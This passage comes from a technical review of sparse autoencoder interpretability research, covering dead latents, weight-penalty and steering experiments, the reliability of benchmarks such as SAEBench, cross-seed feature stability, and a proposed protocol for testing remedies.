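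The small penalty removed so many latents because a silent latent has no reconstruction gradient to counteract it. A latent that fires can have one, since a shorter encoder vector would make the output too short. If the optimiser is Adam, the size of λ_w hardly matters for a silent latent, because Adam divides each gradient by its typical size. A typical encoder weight in 512 dimensions is about 0.04, so at a learning rate of 0.0003 Adam could bring it to zero in roughly 150 steps, even though λ_w is only 10⁻⁴.

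The L2 penalty produced a group of closely aligned latents in TopK SAEs, but generally lowered the cosines in BatchTopK SAEs. The inequality above applies when w·d is fixed, but in a real SAE the penalty can also reduce w·d.

### Steering with the surviving latents

Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether latents can steer Pythia. They chose 300 alive latents at random from each SAE at k = 40 and had a language model describe what activates each one. For every latent with a valid description, they added five times its decoder vector to the residual stream while Pythia continued each of three prompts. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the steered text was more closely related to the described concept than unsteered text.

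| | No penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with a valid description | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steering attempts | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |

The success rate doubled, but only among latents with a valid description. If we count the other 115 latents as failures, the L2 rate is 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be due to chance. This count may be too harsh, since nobody tried to steer with those latents, but it is reasonable for a researcher who needs a description before choosing a latent.

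L2 regularisation makes a described latent more likely to work, but it leaves fewer usable latents overall. If each SAE's success rate held across all its alive latents, about 1,040 latents would work on a typical prompt in the unregularised SAE, compared with about 140 in the regularised one.

All 300 unregularised latents had valid descriptions, which suggests that few of them were silent. So the cosine rule probably didn't hide many dead latents in that SAE.

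Automated interpretability scores were about the same in both SAEs, again counting only latents with valid descriptions. The correlation between these scores and steering success was 0.144 with L2 and 0.060 without it. Both correlations are weak, so a latent with a good description still often failed to steer the model.

Jedryszek and Crook expected L2 to help by making decoder vectors more nearly perpendicular. But at k = 40, the average absolute cosine between alive decoder vectors was 0.042 with L2 and 0.043 without it. They conclude that the better steering comes from removing weak or redundant latents.

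### Which comparisons isolate alignment

These experiments change different things, and some change more than alignment.

| Comparison | Intended change | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, tied or independent start | Starting directions | Little else |
| Brzozowski and Chung, aligned or standard | Inner product fixed at 1 | Starting directions |
| Brzozowski and Chung, aligned or fully tied | Encoder free to tilt | Encoder length |
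| Jedryszek and Crook, MNIST start and decoder | Tied start | Unit-norm decoder |
| Jedryszek and Crook, L2 on Pythia | Shorter encoder vectors | Number of usable latents |

Gao and colleagues' test is the cleanest for the tied start, but it measured dead latents and reconstruction, not whether individual latents were interpretable.

The comparison with full tying shows that a latent's encoder and decoder vectors don't have to be identical for it to stay active. With 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, tied weights left fewer dead latents but made reconstruction worse, whereas aligned training improved both. This fits the argument that the encoder needs some freedom to correct for overlapping features.

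It is less clear how much keeping the constraint throughout training adds to a tied start. Aligned training computes the encoder vector w from the decoder vector d from the first step, so w points partly along d even when A is random. Brzozowski and Chung don't report how they initialised their standard SAEs. In a longer run on Gemma, aligned SAEs had better reconstruction than the public SAEBench SAEs. SAEBench's default code uses a tied start, but its SAEs came from a separate training effort. A direct test would give a standard SAE the aligned SAE's initial weights and then train its encoder without the constraint.

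The L2 results need a different control, an unregularised SAE with about 1,700 latents. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that it would learn largely similar features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) give some support for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, where Pythia-160M latents from different seeds matched more closely in smaller dictionaries, without any weight penalty.

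## How can one tell whether a fix has kept the interpretable features?

Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents, of which 100 each capture one feature and 900 are dead. A supposed fix turns the dead latents into copies of the live ones, so that each feature has ten latents with the same decoder vector. All ten have encoder vectors and biases a tenth of the original size, so each fires at a tenth of the original strength, and their combined output equals that of the original latent.

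If the dead latents become copies of live ones, the dead share falls from 90% to zero, but the SAE still captures only 100 features. Almost every other test gives the same result as before. The reconstruction doesn't change. A classifier that uses one latent is just as accurate, because it can set its own threshold. A description of a latent predicts its firing equally well, and steering with its decoder vector has the same effect. Every latent also has a close match in a second run, provided that run uses the same remedy and captures the same features. Only L0, the number of latents that fire on each token, reveals the copies, because it rises tenfold.

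### Reconstruction and live latents

Reconstruction scores measure what all the latents rebuild together, not whether any single latent captures a feature, and a dominant direction can inflate them.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well reconstruction predicts the recovery of known features. They generated 100-dimensional data from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent whose cosine similarity to the feature was above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of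 them among the most frequent.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 200 SAEs of seven types and found that in real language models, too, better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably improve other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, had slightly worse reconstruction than other types but did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and sparse probing with one latent.

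The share of dead latents measures only whether latents fire. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on language models, 0.1% of latents were dead in fully trained SAEs and 1% in SAEs whose encoder vectors stayed at their random starting values. An SAE can therefore keep nearly all its latents alive without learning what any of them should detect.

### Probing and automated descriptions

High sparse probing accuracy means the dictionary contains a useful latent for each tested concept, but the rest of the dictionary doesn't affect the score. SAEBench's original version uses only five datasets, so an SAE could lose thousands of features without changing its score.

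A large dictionary also gives the probe more chances to find a good latent by luck. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given concept's direction. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09.

Automated interpretability methods score a sample of live latents rather than a list of concepts, so the average includes every copy of a good latent and leaves out missing features. The average can also be high when there is little to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the latents could still get high scores.

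The score can also rise while reconstruction gets worse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared training on randomly chosen activations with training on activations chosen to lie far apart, which favours long vectors. Training on the widely spaced activations gave higher automated scores in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction.

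### SAEs with random parts

If a test measures what an SAE has learned, a trained SAE should do much better on it than one that cannot learn some of its weights. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, whose vectors keep their random starting values;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose vectors can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
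- a frozen encoder, where training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The figures are averages over three seeds. The editing test measures whether an edit can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city.

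| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing one attribute | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The average automated interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match fully trained SAEs, so good results on these tests don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

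Across two language models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing, so "match" is too strong a word. With only three seeds, real differences could easily have gone undetected in the remaining comparisons.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still move partway towards a learned feature. If r is the starting direction and g is a feature perpendicular to it, both unit vectors, then 0.8r + 0.6g is allowed. Its cosine with g is 0.6, about 30 times the typical cosine between random directions in this space. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's vectors have practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but that doesn't rule out this weaker alignment.

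Both decoder restrictions also leave the encoder free to learn, and the encoder alone determines when a latent fires. Sparse probing and automated interpretability measure only this firing, so good scores don't mean that the latents detect random patterns. The frozen encoder is a better control for these tests. It had the lowest single-latent probing accuracy in the table, and only about 30% of its latents had an automated score above 0.7. Still, a random encoder had an accuracy of 0.638, compared with 0.721 for a trained one, so most of the improvement over chance (0.5) doesn't require learned detectors.

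The editing score needs a different baseline. It averages how often the edit changes the intended attribute and how often other attributes stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One SAE on Llama 3 8B, with a frozen decoder, explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485. The fully trained SAE of the same type scored 0.527, so on that layer the test can hardly distinguish a good dictionary from a useless one.

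A dictionary should also be easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire claimed in October 2026, as reported by the Hindustan Times, that about 70% of a sample of neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. If he is right, this test would be harder to pass, though Nanda doubts that such interpretations can be complete.

### How large a difference has to be

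Even a suitable test may be too noisy to compare two SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each SAEBench test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. If the five scores on a test have standard deviation s, single scores for two SAEs must differ by about 3.9s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
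|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Editing one attribute | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Removing a misleading association (10 latents off) | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Disrupting one concept only (50 latents off) | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The probing gain of about 14 points from cosine scoring is well above the threshold. But these thresholds account only for noise in the test, and training the same SAE with a different seed adds more. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. On single-latent probing with five datasets, a different SAE scored best for each seed. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished the four SAEs, and four of those were reconstruction measures.

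The last two tests in the table can score a worse SAE above a better one, which is a more serious problem than noise. When the tester switched off 500 latents, the scores on both tests fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE would look better than a trained one. Chanin also built versions of the tests for synthetic data with known features. A perfect SAE, whose latents were the true features, did worse at removing a misleading association than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The score's rank correlation with how well the decoder matched the true features was 0.65 with 10 latents off and −0.64 with 500 off.

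One possible reason is that a good dictionary stores the association in a few latents, so switching off hundreds more destroys information that the classifier needs. A dictionary that spreads the association over hundreds of latents would lose less of this information. If so, the test would give higher scores to dictionaries with the mixing and duplication that a remedy should prevent. Chanin recommends against using either test, which weakens some of the evidence for whitening and aligned training.

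Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs had room to represent, but it stopped distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents per probe, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though the average cosine between matched latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Do the same latents return?

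Cross-seed sharing can be measured without labels or a language model as judge. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted latents as shared only if both the encoder and decoder vectors matched, a strict rule that Jedryszek and Crook also used.

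On an MLP of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42%. All of these SAEs started with tied weights, so tying the weights at initialisation is not enough to make different runs learn the same latents. The shared fraction was higher after longer training and in SAEs with an L1 penalty, and lower when more latents were active per token.

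Many latents without a match were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing with an accuracy of 0.865. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it and seemed to respond to something else. Paulo and Belrose chose their examples to show such contrasts, and latents that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average. But the unmatched latents with high scores show that one run can miss features that another finds.

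A latent can be interpretable without being stable across SAEs. If a language model had 100,000 equally useful features and each SAE perfectly captured a random 30,000 of them, two SAEs would share about 30% of their latents, even though none of the latents would be wrong.

This can't be the whole explanation for the real SAEs. If each latent on Pythia had an independent 42% chance of recurring in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight of the other runs that Paulo and Belrose trained, but they found that about 35% were. Some latents must recur in nearly every run while others almost never do.

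Gerasimov and colleagues found the same split in their 96 SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Switching off stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned parts of words more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

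These unstable latents span much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in 32-dimensional synthetic data with 100 features, of which 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. For the 20 in the plane, the chance of recurrence was about 25%, and the learned vectors matched the true ones poorly. The SAEs had found the plane but not the features within it. We therefore can't tell from a low sharing rate alone whether an SAE found different good features or cut up a shared subspace arbitrarily.

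A high match rate across seeds doesn't show that latents are interpretable either. The useless latents in Nanda's two SAEs shared an encoder direction across seeds. An absorbing solution can also recur across seeds if it gives the lowest loss. An SAE that learned only the most common features would look very stable, and two runs with the same frozen random decoder would have identical decoder vectors. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, so a close match between two of them may partly reflect their common start.

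Checking whether latents recur can still reveal failures that automated descriptions miss. In the GPT-2 with random weights, latents could get high interpretability scores, but almost none of them recurred reliably.

### More data and the same features

Longer training might seem an easy way to make SAEs agree. Ghosh and colleagues trained four types of SAE on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million SAE by 25 to 50 million, and several SAEBench scores hardly depended on the amount of data. The latents took much longer to settle. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the 500-million SAE rose as follows:

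| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

So two SAEs can work about equally well and still have mostly different latents. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge to the same latents if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best dictionary. In the plane example, many dictionaries may be equally good, and then more data won't determine which one an SAE learns.

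The percentages probably don't measure agreement between independent runs, though. In two of the three matched pairs the paper prints as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. That would almost never happen by chance among at least 16,384 latents, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. If the data also came in the same order, a run on all 500 million activations would match the reference perfectly by construction. Part of the rise may then only show that a longer run ends closer to the reference.

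It is also unclear whether the amount of data or the number of updates caused the difference. The paper says that all runs had the same number of optimisation steps and used each activation once. With batches of 2,048, these statements can't both be true, because 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000.

Runs with different starting weights give better evidence that more training helps only up to a point. In tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of latents that almost never recurred fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after training on 10 billion tokens.

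### Steering and known features

Steering is a useful check, because a latent can activate on the right inputs and still have the wrong effect on the model's output. But the success rate is an average over the latents that the tester chose, so it can rise even when a fix removes most of the dictionary, as happened with the L2 weight penalty. A latent whose vector combines two concepts can also pass if its description names only one, because a judge who looks for the named concept will count the attempt as a success.

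With synthetic data, one can count the missing features directly by checking whether each true feature has a matching latent. Averaging match scores over latents would not reveal them. In the example with ten copies, every live latent matches a true feature perfectly, so that average would be 1. If the data had 1,000 features, averaging over features would reveal that 900 had no latent. Matching latents and features one to one, as Chanin does, also exposes the copies, since only one of the ten can be matched to the feature.

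Success on synthetic data may not carry over to real models. TopK recovered Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic features far better than the other SAEs did, but on Gemma it beat the restricted versions no more clearly than other SAEs did. The synthetic features were also independent of one another, so the test left out the correlations that cause mixing and absorption.

### An adequate test

A convincing test of a remedy would combine several of these measures.

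1. Train ordinary and modified SAEs on the same activations, with the same number of latents and at several values of L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend values between 20 and 200. Compare SAEs with the same L0, then SAEs with the same reconstruction error outside any dominant direction. It is rarely possible to match both at once, so an improvement should appear in both comparisons.

2. Use several seeds for each method, with different starting weights. The probing accuracy of the fully trained SAEs in the table of restricted versions had a standard deviation of 0.026 between seeds. With three runs per method and that much variation in each, a difference has to reach about 0.06 to be reliable. Each of those SAEs took about 12 hours on one GPU, so two methods, three seeds and three values of L0 would take nine days.

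3. Add controls. A frozen encoder shows how much of a score needs no learned detectors. If the remedy changes the number of live latents, an ordinary SAE of that smaller or larger size shows whether the number alone explains the result.

4. Test the recovery of known features, first in synthetic data where features overlap, occur together and differ in frequency. For each feature, record whether the SAE has one latent for it, several, a mixture or none. Then use labelled concepts in a real model, including cases such as "short", where a general latent might wrongly stay silent.

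5. List the concepts that disappeared. Totals can hide losses. On the protein model ESM3, centring raised the number of detected concepts from 73 to 127, but the totals would be the same if it had lost 30 of the original 73 and gained 84 others. Since ordinary runs also differ from one another, a concept counts as lost only if it is missing from the modified SAEs more often than from the ordinary ones.

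If no single latent detects a concept any more, three further classifiers can show why. If a classifier on the language model's own activations fails, those activations did not contain the concept. If it succeeds but a classifier on the SAE's reconstruction fails, the SAE has dropped the concept. If both succeed, a classifier on about five latents can show whether a small group of them now represents the concept together.

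Labelled lists cover only concepts that someone thought to include. To find other losses, one can look for latents that recur in most ordinary runs but have no match in the modified ones. A judge can then describe these latents without knowing which method produced them. Rare features need particular attention because losing them barely changes the reconstruction error.
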